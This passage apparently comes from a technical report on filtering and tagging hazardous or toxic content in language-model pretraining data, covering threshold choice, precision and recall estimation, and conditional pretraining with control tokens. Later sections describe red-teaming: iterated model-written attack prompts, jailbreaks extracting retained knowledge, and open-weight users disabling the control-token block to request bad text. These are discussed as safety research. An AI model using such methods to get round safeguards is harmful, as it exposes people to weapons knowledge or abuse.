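Stored labels can also reduce the number of documents another classifier has to process. Essential AI selected every document with a mathematics label, about 116 million, and ran the mathematics classifier made for the FineMath dataset only on those. The FineMath team had run it on 7.1 billion documents. A model trained on Essential AI's selection scored 22.4% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 26.4% for one trained on FineMath. Essential AI didn't use FineMath's method for extracting formulas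 from web pages, which may explain part of the difference.

The mathematics label worked well as a first stage because it caught about 98% of pages from a list of known mathematics sites while keeping only 0.5% of the corpus. A biology label could similarly narrow the search for hazardous virology, but it would miss relevant passages in documents labeled as history or news. The developer would need to score a random sample of the documents without the biology label to estimate how much relevant material it missed.

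Essential AI acknowledges that labeling everything cost much more than building any one specialized dataset. It expects the cost to be worthwhile because others can reuse the labels, and it estimates that a researcher can write a query for a new chemistry corpus in under 15 minutes. A single classifier is cheaper for a developer with one stable target. Broad labels make more sense for developers who expect to change the definition or add targets, but they also have to consider the cost of computing many features for every document.

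## Measuring errors on the real corpus and setting the threshold

Once every document has a stored score, changing the threshold takes almost no compute. Choosing a good one is harder, because the developer needs to know how much harmless text each threshold would remove and how much target content it would leave behind. The developer can't learn this from a test set alone, because target content is usually far rarer in the corpus and the harmless documents are different too.

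### Why a rare target lowers precision

Suppose a corpus has 15 billion documents and 0.1% of them are target content. A classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% would give these results, in millions of documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target content | 14.25 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Harmless | 149.85 | 14,835.15 | 14,985 |
| Total | 164.1 | 14,835.9 | 15,000 |

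The classifier flags 164.1 million documents, of which 14.25 million are targets and about 150 million are harmless, so its precision is about 9%. It also leaves 750,000 target documents in the corpus.

On a test set in which half the documents are target content, the same classifier would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 0.97. On the corpus, its F1 score is 0.16. The whole difference comes from prevalence. With prevalence p, recall R and false-positive rate F:

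precision = p × R ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

To reach even 50% precision at this prevalence, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag only nine or ten of 10,000 harmless test documents, which is too few to measure the rate well.

A recall of 95% can also miss a lot of text. At 700 tokens each, the 750,000 missed documents contain about 525 million tokens. For comparison, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The missed documents would probably have less effect per token, because they would be scattered through some 10 trillion others. But the amount of missed text grows with the corpus, so a recall that is good enough for a small corpus may be too low for a large one.

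### The same gap in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, and the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, confirmed 0.94% of the corpus as target content. If the classifier was right about all the flagged documents, the blocklist's precision was 0.94 ÷ 8.42, or about 11%, compared with 44% and 58% on the two test sets.

The test figures were so high because target content made up 36% and 43% of the test sets but, by the classifier's count, only about 1% of the corpus. If the blocklist had the same false-positive rates on the corpus as on the test sets (69% and 53%), its precision there would have been less than 2%. Its precision was probably higher, because the blocklist is less likely to wrongly flag ordinary web pages than biology papers. The classifier's decisions imply that the blocklist's false-positive rate on the corpus was about 7.6%.

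The test sets were misleading because they had too much target content, which raised measured precision, and unusually difficult harmless documents, which lowered it. A developer can't count on these effects to cancel out.

The 11% is also uncertain. It matches the share that Llama labeled as target content in a sample of flagged web pages, but the classifier had trained on most of those labels, so the match isn't independent evidence. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labeling large amounts of it would have been difficult. They acknowledge that their false-positive rates are probably high. They infer that recall was high enough because the filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP questions.

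That inference says little about hazardous subjects with few or no WMDP questions.

### Estimating precision

Measuring precision doesn't require large amounts of labeling. The developer draws a random sample of flagged documents, has experts label them, and calculates the share that are target content. If that share is P in a sample of n documents, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(P × (1 − P) ÷ n)

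For the example above, 400 labels would give a precision of 9%, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The margin depends on the sample size, so it is the same whether the filter flagged 1 million documents or 100 million.

Even a fairly small sample can give a useful estimate. If the 975 documents audited for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were sampled at random, the 2.7% precision measured on them has a margin of error of only about 1 percentage point.

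The labelers should not see the scores, and their batch should include some unflagged documents so that they don't assume everything in it is hazardous. Calculating precision separately for each source also helps, since a filter may work well on scientific papers and badly on forum posts. A developer who wants to know how many harmless tokens the filter removes should weight each document by its length.

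A language model can do the first round of labeling, but its judgments vary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a language model to judge short comments added to training documents. Over about 50 revisions of the prompt, the model's agreement with human reviewers rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55, but rerunning the same prompt could change the kappa by about 0.13. Judging whether a document is hazardous may be easier than judging those comments, but a developer should still compare several runs with expert labels.

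### Estimating recall when misses are rare

Recall is much harder to measure, because the developer has to find target content among the documents that the filter did not flag. In the example, only about 1 in 20,000 of those documents is target content, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 60% of the time.

If a random sample of unflagged documents contains no target content, it still puts an upper limit on the miss rate, which here means the share of unflagged documents that are target content. If the miss rate is r, the chance of finding no target content in n documents is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a sample of n documents contains no target content, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3 ÷ n.

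| Sample with no hits | Highest likely miss rate | Missed documents at that rate | Recall at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45 million | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 4.5 million | 76% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.74 million | 95% |

A sample of 1,000 documents with no target content could still come from a filter that misses three-quarters of that content. Showing that recall is at least 95% takes a sample of about 60,000 documents with none. A filter with exactly 95% recall would usually fail that test, because a sample of that size would contain three misses on average.

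The table also assumes that the developer knows how many target documents the filter caught. In practice the developer must also estimate this number, by multiplying the number of flagged documents by the measured precision. With only 400 labels, the estimate could be off by about a third in either direction.

Experts are unlikely to read 60,000 documents, but a language model could. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label about 75,000. However, even a very accurate model makes more mistakes than there are real hits. If it wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless documents as target content, it will produce about 60 false hits along with the three real ones. Experts should therefore check every hit, though they still won't see the target documents the model misses.

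### Sampling by score band

Most missed documents probably score just below the threshold, so the developer can learn more by taking extra samples there. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform has missed. The platform sorts the visible comments into bands by classifier score, has people label a random sample from each band, and weights the results by the size of the band. For a corpus:

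missed documents = Σ Nⱼ × hⱼ ÷ nⱼ

recall = target documents caught ÷ (target documents caught + missed documents)

Here Nⱼ is the number of unflagged documents in band j, nⱼ is the number labeled, and hⱼ is the number of those that are target content. A poor classifier makes the estimate of missed documents less precise but doesn't bias it, because the labels come from people.

For example, the 750,000 missed documents might fall into three bands below a threshold of 0.5:

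| Score | Documents | Target documents | Labels | Expected hits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 36 million | 500,000 | 6,000 | 83 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 800 million | 200,000 | 18,000 | 4.5 |
| Below 0.01 | 14 billion | 50,000 | 36,000 | 0.13 |

Each hit in the top band represents 6,000 documents and each hit in the bottom band represents nearly 400,000, so the estimate must weight them accordingly. Without the weights, 88 hits in 60,000 labels would give an estimate of about 22 million missed documents.

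*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of an estimate like this as the sum of the variances in each band, multiplied by the square of the band's share of the data. For the number of missed documents, the standard error is:

√(Σ Nⱼ² × rⱼ × (1 − rⱼ) ÷ nⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of target content in band j. In the example it comes to about 177,000 documents, compared with 431,000 for a simple random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about six times as many labels to match it.

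This gain depends on labeling high-scoring documents at a much higher rate than the rest. If the developer divided the 60,000 labels in proportion to the size of each band, 94% would go to the bottom band and the standard error would be 429,000, barely lower than with random sampling.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) samples each band in proportion to its size, because a developer can't know how variable a band is before labeling any of it. To compensate, it makes documents with informative scores more likely to be chosen within each band. A document that is five times as likely to be chosen then counts one-fifth as much in the error estimate.

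The method was about 9 times as efficient as random sampling for finding classifier errors on images of handwritten digits, but only 1.4 times as efficient on credit defaults. The classifiers in these tests were wrong on 0.44% to 19% of cases, so the gains might be quite different for misses that occur once in 20,000 documents. For a corpus, a practical compromise is to label a small pilot sample from every band first, then use the remaining labels where they would reduce the standard error most.

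*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a simpler version on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. It sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. The paper also calculated an overall F1 score as a weighted average of the bands' F1 scores, which generally doesn't equal the F1 score for the whole collection. It is safer to weight the counts of hits and errors first, then calculate the rates from the totals.

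Even with score bands, the lowest band remains a weak point. If 36,000 labeled documents from that band included no hazardous ones, the band could still contain about 1.2 million that the classifier missed. Recall could then be as low as 88%, even if the estimates for the other two bands were exact. Some hazardous documents may well score near zero, particularly if they are in a language or format that the classifier never trained on. Sampling separately by language and source, or by the scores of a different kind of classifier, would make such groups easier to find.

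### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose that keeping a target document does harm A and removing a harmless one does harm B. If a document has probability P of being target content, removing it is worthwhile when P × A is greater than (1 − P) × B, which means:

P > B ÷ (A + B)

If keeping a hazardous document is as bad as removing a harmless one, the developer should remove documents whose probability of being hazardous is above 0.5. If it is 94 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 0.0105.

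*Deep Ignorance* uses those two thresholds, but O'Brien and colleagues did not derive them from costs. They did minimal tuning to avoid overfitting.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 raised the share of annealing documents removed from 2.02% to 4.96%, an increase of about 2.6 million documents. To judge whether that was worthwhile, the developer should measure precision among the additional documents, because the filter's overall precision also counts those that both thresholds remove. If only 5% of the additional documents were hazardous, the lower threshold would remove 19 additional harmless documents for each additional hazardous one.

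Whether that is acceptable depends on the filter's purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. Leftover text about AI could have spoiled the comparison, so the study favored recall and used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. It replaced the flagged documents with others from the corpus, and its models performed about equally well on general benchmarks. But it describes this kind of rule-based filter as unlikely to be suitable for production models, where the lost text would matter more.

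The best threshold also depends on the size of the model, since Rathi and Radford found that larger models cope better with aggressive filtering.

### Why a score is not a probability

The cost rule requires the probability that a document in the real corpus is target content, and a classifier's raw score rarely equals that probability. One reason is that the training data usually has a much higher share of target content than the corpus does. Target content made up about 34% of the training documents for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, but probably closer to 11% of the blocklist-flagged documents it scored.

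A developer can make a rough correction using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If s is the score, t is the share of target content in training, and p is the share among the documents being scored:

corrected odds = (s ÷ (1 − s)) × (p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ (t ÷ (1 − t))

With t at 34% and p at 11%, the correction turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of about 19%, and a score of 0.0105 into about 0.25%. A threshold of 0.0105 would then make sense only if keeping a hazardous document were nearly 400 times as bad as removing a harmless one. The correction assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mixture and that each class looks the same in training as in the corpus. Neither assumption is likely to be fully true here, because most of the training examples of target content were papers and rewrites of papers.

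A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 20% of documents with a score of 0.2 are target content. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a study of how to test classifiers on rare categories, warns that many neural networks are poorly calibrated, especially on those categories. When documents are scored in chunks, a highest chunk score of 0.1 may also be weaker evidence for a book than for a short page, because the book's score is the largest of many.

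The labels from each score band can correct all of this at once, because the share of target content in a band estimates the real probability. In the earlier example, documents with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 have a 1.4% chance of being target content. If keeping a hazardous document is 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the cutoff is 1.05%, so the developer should lower the threshold to 0.1. Recall would rise from 95% to about 98%, and the filter would remove another 35.5 million harmless documents. Documents in the next band down have a 0.025% chance, so they should stay in the corpus.

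These estimates and the threshold itself apply only to one classifier, one way of combining chunks and one corpus. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 for their filter at Anthropic doesn't mean that it was more lenient than the *Deep Ignorance* filter at 0.0105, because the two classifiers used different models, labels and definitions. To compare classifiers fairly, a developer can set each one to remove the same share of the corpus and then compare their recall.

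### Anthropic's threshold sweep

Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by filtering the corpus at several thresholds, training a model on each result, and comparing each model with one trained on unfiltered text.

They used WMDP questions to measure knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, prose and code separately. For the multiple-choice tests, they calculated how much of the model's above-chance performance survived:

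relative score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − chance)

At the chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. This gives a relative score of 0.67, meaning the model lost about a third of its measurable knowledge. Each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the loss is roughly 33%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. None of the other tests showed a significant drop.

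Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt results in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. The mathematics results were noisier, and some thresholds appeared to help while others appeared to hurt. Random variation is the most likely explanation, and it could affect the other curves too.

A sweep like this measures what the developer ultimately cares about, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. But it requires a training run for every threshold, and the best threshold for a medium-sized model may not be the best for a larger one. Choosing a threshold on the same questions used to report the result can also make the filter look slightly better than it is. To avoid this, a developer can choose the threshold using half the questions and report results on the other half.

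Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the corpus the filter removed at 0.939, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much harmless text it removed to achieve this reduction, or compare its efficiency with other filters'.

### What removing harmless text costs

In the 15-billion-document example, the filter removes about 1% of the harmless text. These false positives tend to cluster in subjects close to the target. The loss would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over every subject, but if the corpus had 600 million harmless documents on biology and medicine and all the false positives were among them, the filter would remove a quarter of those documents.

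One way to detect such losses is to search the corpus for documents known to be valuable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes such a check on the data for a general language model, using useful factual pages from the top five search results. The final selection included 35% of these pages, the filters had discarded another 24%, and the remaining 41% had never been collected. The filters had therefore removed about two-fifths of the useful pages in the raw corpus.

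The developers traced part of the loss to a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters. Running an 8-billion-parameter classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so they built a multi-stage pipeline that keeps about 95% of relevant documents using less than a tenth of that compute. A developer of a biology filter could run the same kind of check with a list of virology textbooks and vaccine papers. They could similarly check recall with a list of hazardous documents that nobody used to build the filter.

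Even text that looks worthless may have some value. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether quality filters still help when a developer has plenty of compute but a limited amount of text. They took random samples of Common Crawl, starting with 670 million tokens, and made five filtered versions of the smallest sample:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---:|
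| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules, which combine these and others | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a fastText quality classifier | 2.1% |

They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often repeating the text many times, to find the best result each dataset could produce regardless of compute. They measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text, two of them filtered web corpora, so the test did not obviously favor raw web pages.

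Unfiltered text gave the worst results when models were trained with little compute, but with enough compute, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, but unfiltered text still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues increased this to 100 million.

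Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately useless text. Large models tolerated documents made of random letters, and some benefited from web pages with the words shuffled. They suggest that a large model can learn to separate such text from the rest and still learn from it which words tend to occur together. A small model lacks the capacity to do this.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the amount of text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat the RefinedWeb version after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but it took about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover would take around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This projection is only a rough indication because it extends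 the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the main limit.

These results are a good reason to care about false positives, since the harmless text that a hazard filter removes may become more valuable as compute grows. But they don't show that developers should stop filtering hazardous content. Mohri and colleagues judged each dataset by how well a model trained on it predicted general text. A hazard filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject, and better prediction of general text doesn't make up for the model knowing how to build a weapon.

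The five quality filters removed between 50% and 98% of the tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed less than 10% of documents. When a filter removes that little, a developer can usually replace the lost text, or repeat some of the remaining text, without much loss of general ability.

If anything, the experiments strengthen the case for high recall, because a model that can learn something useful from pages of scrambled words may also learn from the few hazardous documents a filter misses.

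## Tagging text as good or bad instead of removing it

A developer can also use the scores for conditional pretraining, which keeps the whole corpus and adds control tokens that mark text as good or bad.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues made the main case for this method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They wanted models that would not produce insults, private details or badly formatted code. They believed that filtering all such text out of a corpus severely limits a model's abilities and can make the model less robust and more biased, so they kept the text and taught the model not to imitate it by default.

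### How the tags work

The method has six steps:

1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code.
2. Score each segment with a reward model, which here means any function that rates how desirable a piece of text is.
3. Put the good token before a segment if its score is at or above a threshold, and the bad token before it otherwise.
4. Leave a random 1% of segments without a tag.
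5. Train the model with the ordinary loss on the text and the tags together.
6. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so that the model can't write either one.

In an invented example for toxicity, the reward is the negative of the toxicity probability, and a sentence counts as good if that probability is at most 0.00056. Korbak and colleagues appear to have used this threshold.

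| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Tag |
|---|---:|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.0004 | Good |
| The driver is a useless idiot. | 0.98 | Bad |
| I got home at seven. | 0.0003 | Good |

The model reads the three sentences in their original order, each with its tag in front. The third sentence shows the model that good text can follow an insult, which a chatbot needs to learn so it can respond well when a user is rude.

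For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and tags c₁ to cₙ, training maximizes:

log P(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σ log P(cᵢ | everything before cᵢ) + Σ log P(xᵢ | cᵢ and everything before cᵢ)

The second sum teaches the model what good and bad text look like, and the first teaches it to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad. Step 6 blocks the control tokens because otherwise a model that had just read a hostile message might generate the bad token and continue with an insult.

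Earlier work put control tokens before whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked substantially better. A document tag would give all three sentences in the example the same label, although only one is an insult.

Leaving 1% of the training text untagged slightly improved the models' general ability and did almost no harm to their behavior. Korbak and colleagues suspect it helped because ordinary, untagged text would otherwise be unlike anything the models saw in training.

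### The 2023 experiments

They tested the method on three tasks, each with its own scorer:

| Task | Scorer | What makes a segment bad |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic language | Detoxify, a comment classifier with 124 million parameters | A toxicity probability above the threshold |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, which combines search patterns with a name recognizer | Any detection in the sentence |
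| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | pycodestyle, a program that checks code | Any violation on the line |

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public English corpus, for the first two tasks and from 1.5 million Python files for the third.

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with standard training and four other methods:

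- Filtering discards documents whose average score is below a threshold, then repeats the rest to reach the same number of training tokens.
- Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good segments, but on bad ones it trains the model to give the actual tokens a lower probability.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on every segment but gives more weight to those with higher scores.
- Advantage-weighted regression bases the weight on how far a segment's score exceeds what the model expected.

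Each model then generated 4,096 short samples without a prompt, and the task's scorer graded them. As a rough measure of general ability, Korbak and colleagues also calculated how far each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on text GPT-3 had generated. For the code task, they used a related model trained on code in place of GPT-3.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with tagging, a 13-fold reduction. The score with tagging was still falling when training ended. Tagging was also the only method that was never worse than a rival on both measures in any of the three tasks.

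Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text, and it beat tagging on code style. But on personal information and code style, it moved the models furthest from the larger model's predictions. The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity well but did little for code style.

Tagging did little damage to other abilities in English. The tagged models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones on LAMBADA, and after fine-tuning they came closest to the standard models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. But their samples were somewhat less varied. On HumanEval, a programming test, tagging did no better than filtering, and only filtering matched standard training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

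The main weakness of these results is that Detoxify both labeled the training text and graded the samples. The 13-fold reduction shows that the model learned to avoid text that Detoxify scores as toxic. If Detoxify misses a kind of insult, text containing it is tagged as good in training and isn't counted as toxic in the test.

The personal information scorer can penalize harmless text because its name recognizer detects any person, place or organization. A sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm could get the bad token. A model could therefore improve its score by avoiding names, which would make it less useful without protecting anyone's privacy.

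#### Choosing the threshold

Korbak and colleagues tried a range of reward thresholds for both tagging and filtering. Raising the threshold puts the good token on fewer segments when tagging and removes more documents when filtering. They chose the settings that best combined few unwanted outputs with similarity to the larger model.

The thresholds were strict. One detection or style violation was enough for a bad tag. The toxicity cutoff was 0.00056, which is presumably a probability, since the paper prints it as positive although its toxicity rewards are negative. If so, a sentence that Detoxify rated even 0.1% likely to be toxic got the bad tag. This cutoff must have put many harmless sentences in the bad group, but the model still trained on them.

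#### Attacks and late tagging

Samples written without a prompt don't show how a model responds to someone trying to provoke it. Korbak and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's InstructGPT write prompts to elicit bad output. Over ten rounds, they gave it some of the most successful prompts so far as examples for writing new ones. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models did up to ten times better than the standard ones. The most effective prompt produced an average toxicity of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the tagged one.

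Tagging made the models harder to provoke, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. The attacks kept getting more effective, with no sign of leveling off after ten rounds.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could add the tags later, by using them only for the rest of training in models that had completed 50% or 90% of it without them. On personal information, the best scores from late tagging were 0.0018 and 0.0023, compared with 0.0013 for tagging from the start (lower is better). A model trained with tags from the start also needed ten rounds of attacks to become as bad as a late-tagged model was after one. Late tagging is harder partly because new control tokens disrupt an existing model, and its behavior and abilities both got notably worse for the first 100 million tokens.

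### Harm tags in later models

PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model, used control tokens for toxicity. Korbak and colleagues describe its results as good even though only a fraction of the pretraining data had tokens. Tagging only part of the corpus saves compute, because the developer needs to score only that part. But the model still learns ordinary web language from the untagged text, so it depends more on someone supplying the right token when it generates text.

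In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) marked potentially unsafe content with a single tag. They inserted it at random positions throughout each unsafe segment, with the number of insertions equal to 5% of the segment's length. Safe text had no tag. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

Their scorer graded text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). It combined a fine-tuned embedding model with a prompted language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and kept the higher grade. Keeping the higher grade favored recall over precision, as did giving extra weight to unsafe examples when training the embedding model.

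Other models tried as scorers were far too sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about robotic sunglasses a grade of 4 because of "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Qwen model flagged kindergarten Christmas worksheets as illegal activity.

Maini and colleagues had no token marking good text to start generation from, so they used the harm tag to steer the model away from harmful text. Their method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations. At each step, it checks how likely the model is to produce the harm tag next, discards the half of the candidates where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The model acts as its own harm classifier, but this takes extra computation for every token it generates.

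The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and their training combined the tags with several kinds of synthetic text. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the models had also gone through safety training and then been fine-tuned on school mathematics. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens earlier safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
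| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text graded 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text graded 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text graded 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral education based on the refusals | 20.0% |
| With harm tags as well | 8.4% |

Each row from the third onward adds to the one before. The last step, from 20.0% to 8.4%, is the best evidence for the tags, although the 8.4% probably also reflects the effect of SafeBeam. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which agrees with what Korbak and colleagues found about late tagging.

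The best time to start may depend on how the model generates text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when the whole set of measures from *Safety Pretraining* began. With SafeBeam, models were safest when the measures were in place from the beginning of pretraining, but with ordinary generation they were safest when the measures started partway through. This may be because SafeBeam relies on the model to predict the tag, which it does better after more training on tagged text.

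*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* applied the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to a different corpus and found 5.5% of the tokens in documents graded 3 or higher, which gives an idea of how much text a developer would tag. This seems to be the same classifier whose most severe grade was correct for only 2.7% of the documents in an audit. If it was similarly inaccurate on Maini and colleagues' corpus, their method worked even though many of the harm tags were on harmless pages.

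### Tests on larger models

Two papers from 2026 tested related methods on larger models, but neither used binary harm tags. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted documents into five quality grades and wrote the grade in ordinary words at the start of each document, so they didn't need to add special tokens to the vocabulary.

They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens, with labels only on mathematics and code. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In a second experiment, they continued training a model that had already processed 95 billion tokens:

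| Share of data with quality labels | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None | 46.8 |
| 15% | 53.1 |
| All | 53.2 |

Labeling 15% of the data was therefore almost as good as labeling everything, at least when the developer chose the subjects in which quality differed most clearly. This supports tagging only part of a corpus, but harmful text isn't confined to a few subjects the way mathematics is, so harm tags may need to cover more of the data.

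Cui and colleagues also took models that had already trained on 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens without labels, and trained them on up to about 34 billion more tokens with labels. The results were mixed. After further training on code, the 18-trillion-token model scored about 10 points higher on HumanEval with labels than without, but nearly 5 points lower on another programming test.

In some cases, labels at this stage only reduced the loss in accuracy after the extra training. The same model scored 92.1% on a school mathematics test before the extra training on mathematics, 87.5% after it with labels, and 78.3% after it without labels. These experiments show that labels can still help late in training, but they don't test what happens when a model sees labels throughout training on trillions of tokens.

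*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used short comments instead of tags. In each comment, an imagined assistant judges the text so far against a written set of values. The paper trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The comments covered all the documents the classifier graded as harmful, plus an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text so that the model wouldn't associate the assistant only with harmful subjects. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made the corpus 0.55% longer.

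The models with comments resisted attacks better than both the standard model and a filtered model, which was trained with the loss masked on harmful documents. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining was enough to produce this improvement. Adding them from the start led to better choices in moral dilemmas than adding them late, and this advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in this one. But comments contain far more information than a good or bad token, so binary tags might not have the same effect.

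### What tagging demands of the scorer

Conditional pretraining with two tags requires a label for nearly every segment, whereas filtering requires scores only for documents that might be removed. In the toxicity experiment, the classifier, Detoxify, was as large as the model being trained. By the formula given earlier, scoring would have taken about a third as much compute as training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add about 0.6% to training compute.

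A developer can reduce this further by first running a fast word-list filter and giving the good token to everything that passes. However, hostile sentences that contain none of the listed words would then be tagged as good. It may be safer to leave the text that passes the filter untagged. The models already have to handle some untagged text, and the results with partial labels suggest that they can handle more.

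The effect of errors is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a corpus has 1 million sentences of equal length, 5% of them are harmful, and the scorer has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

| Error | If the developer removes flagged sentences | If the developer tags them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmful sentences missed | They make up 1.1% of the remaining text | They make up 1.1% of the text tagged good |
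| 47,500 harmless sentences flagged | The model never sees them | The model learns from them, but as bad text |

Tagging is therefore no more forgiving of low recall than filtering is.

False positives do less harm with tagging than with removal. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for a bad tag, which raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 20%. Harmful sentences then make up about 0.3% of the text tagged good. Removal at that threshold would discard 190,000 harmless sentences that tagging would keep. The very strict toxicity threshold in the 2023 experiments is therefore reasonable for tagging.

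But wrong tags still cause problems. At the lower bar, only 20% of the sentences tagged as bad are harmful, so the difference between the two tokens is less clear. The errors may also cluster in certain kinds of text. For example, the blocklist used for C4 flagged 42% of documents in African American English. If a developer used it for tagging, the model would keep its knowledge of the dialect but learn to avoid writing it after the good token. A benchmark of language understanding might not detect this, so the developer should also compare what the model writes with and without the token.

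The scorer must also suit the length of the segments. Detoxify was trained mainly on short comments, which is why Korbak and colleagues gave it sentences instead of whole documents. But a single sentence can be misleading. "Then add the second one slowly" could come from a cake recipe or a weapons manual. Similarly, whether a line of code breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it. The scorer can be given the surrounding text as context while labeling only the current segment.

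#### How much longer the text becomes

Adding a one-token tag to each sentence makes English training text 4% longer if sentences average 25 tokens. Tagging each line of code adds 10% if lines average 10 tokens. These averages are assumptions, so a developer should measure the actual averages on a sample of the corpus.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4% increase would require nearly seven times as much compute as scoring the text with Detoxify. A developer with a fixed budget would instead have to train on about 4% less text. A training window of 4,096 tokens would also contain about 158 tags, leaving around 3,940 tokens for text.

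Tagging only harmful text avoids most of this added length. If 5.5% of tokens are in unsafe segments and the tags make those segments 5% longer, the corpus becomes about 0.3% longer. A single tag at the start of each 700-token document would add even less, about 0.14%, but would lose the advantage of tagging individual segments.

### The model still learns the harmful text

The main objection to tagging, which Chen and colleagues raise in their work on weapons-related text, is that the model still learns the harmful knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) may extract it. The 2023 attack experiments support this concern, because models trained on tagged text produced more unwanted text as the prompts improved.

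The objection is even stronger for models with public weights. The block on the control tokens is part of the software that generates text, so anyone who runs the model themselves can turn it off. They could then put the bad token at the start of the input to request the kind of text the developer wanted to avoid.

The usual reply is that a model may need to see bad text to recognize and avoid it. The best evidence for this in *Safety Pretraining* is that attacks succeeded more often against a model trained only on text graded 0 than against one trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues explain that the first model had never seen unsafe patterns and so never learned how to respond to them. The two models had nearly the same average score on standard benchmarks, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

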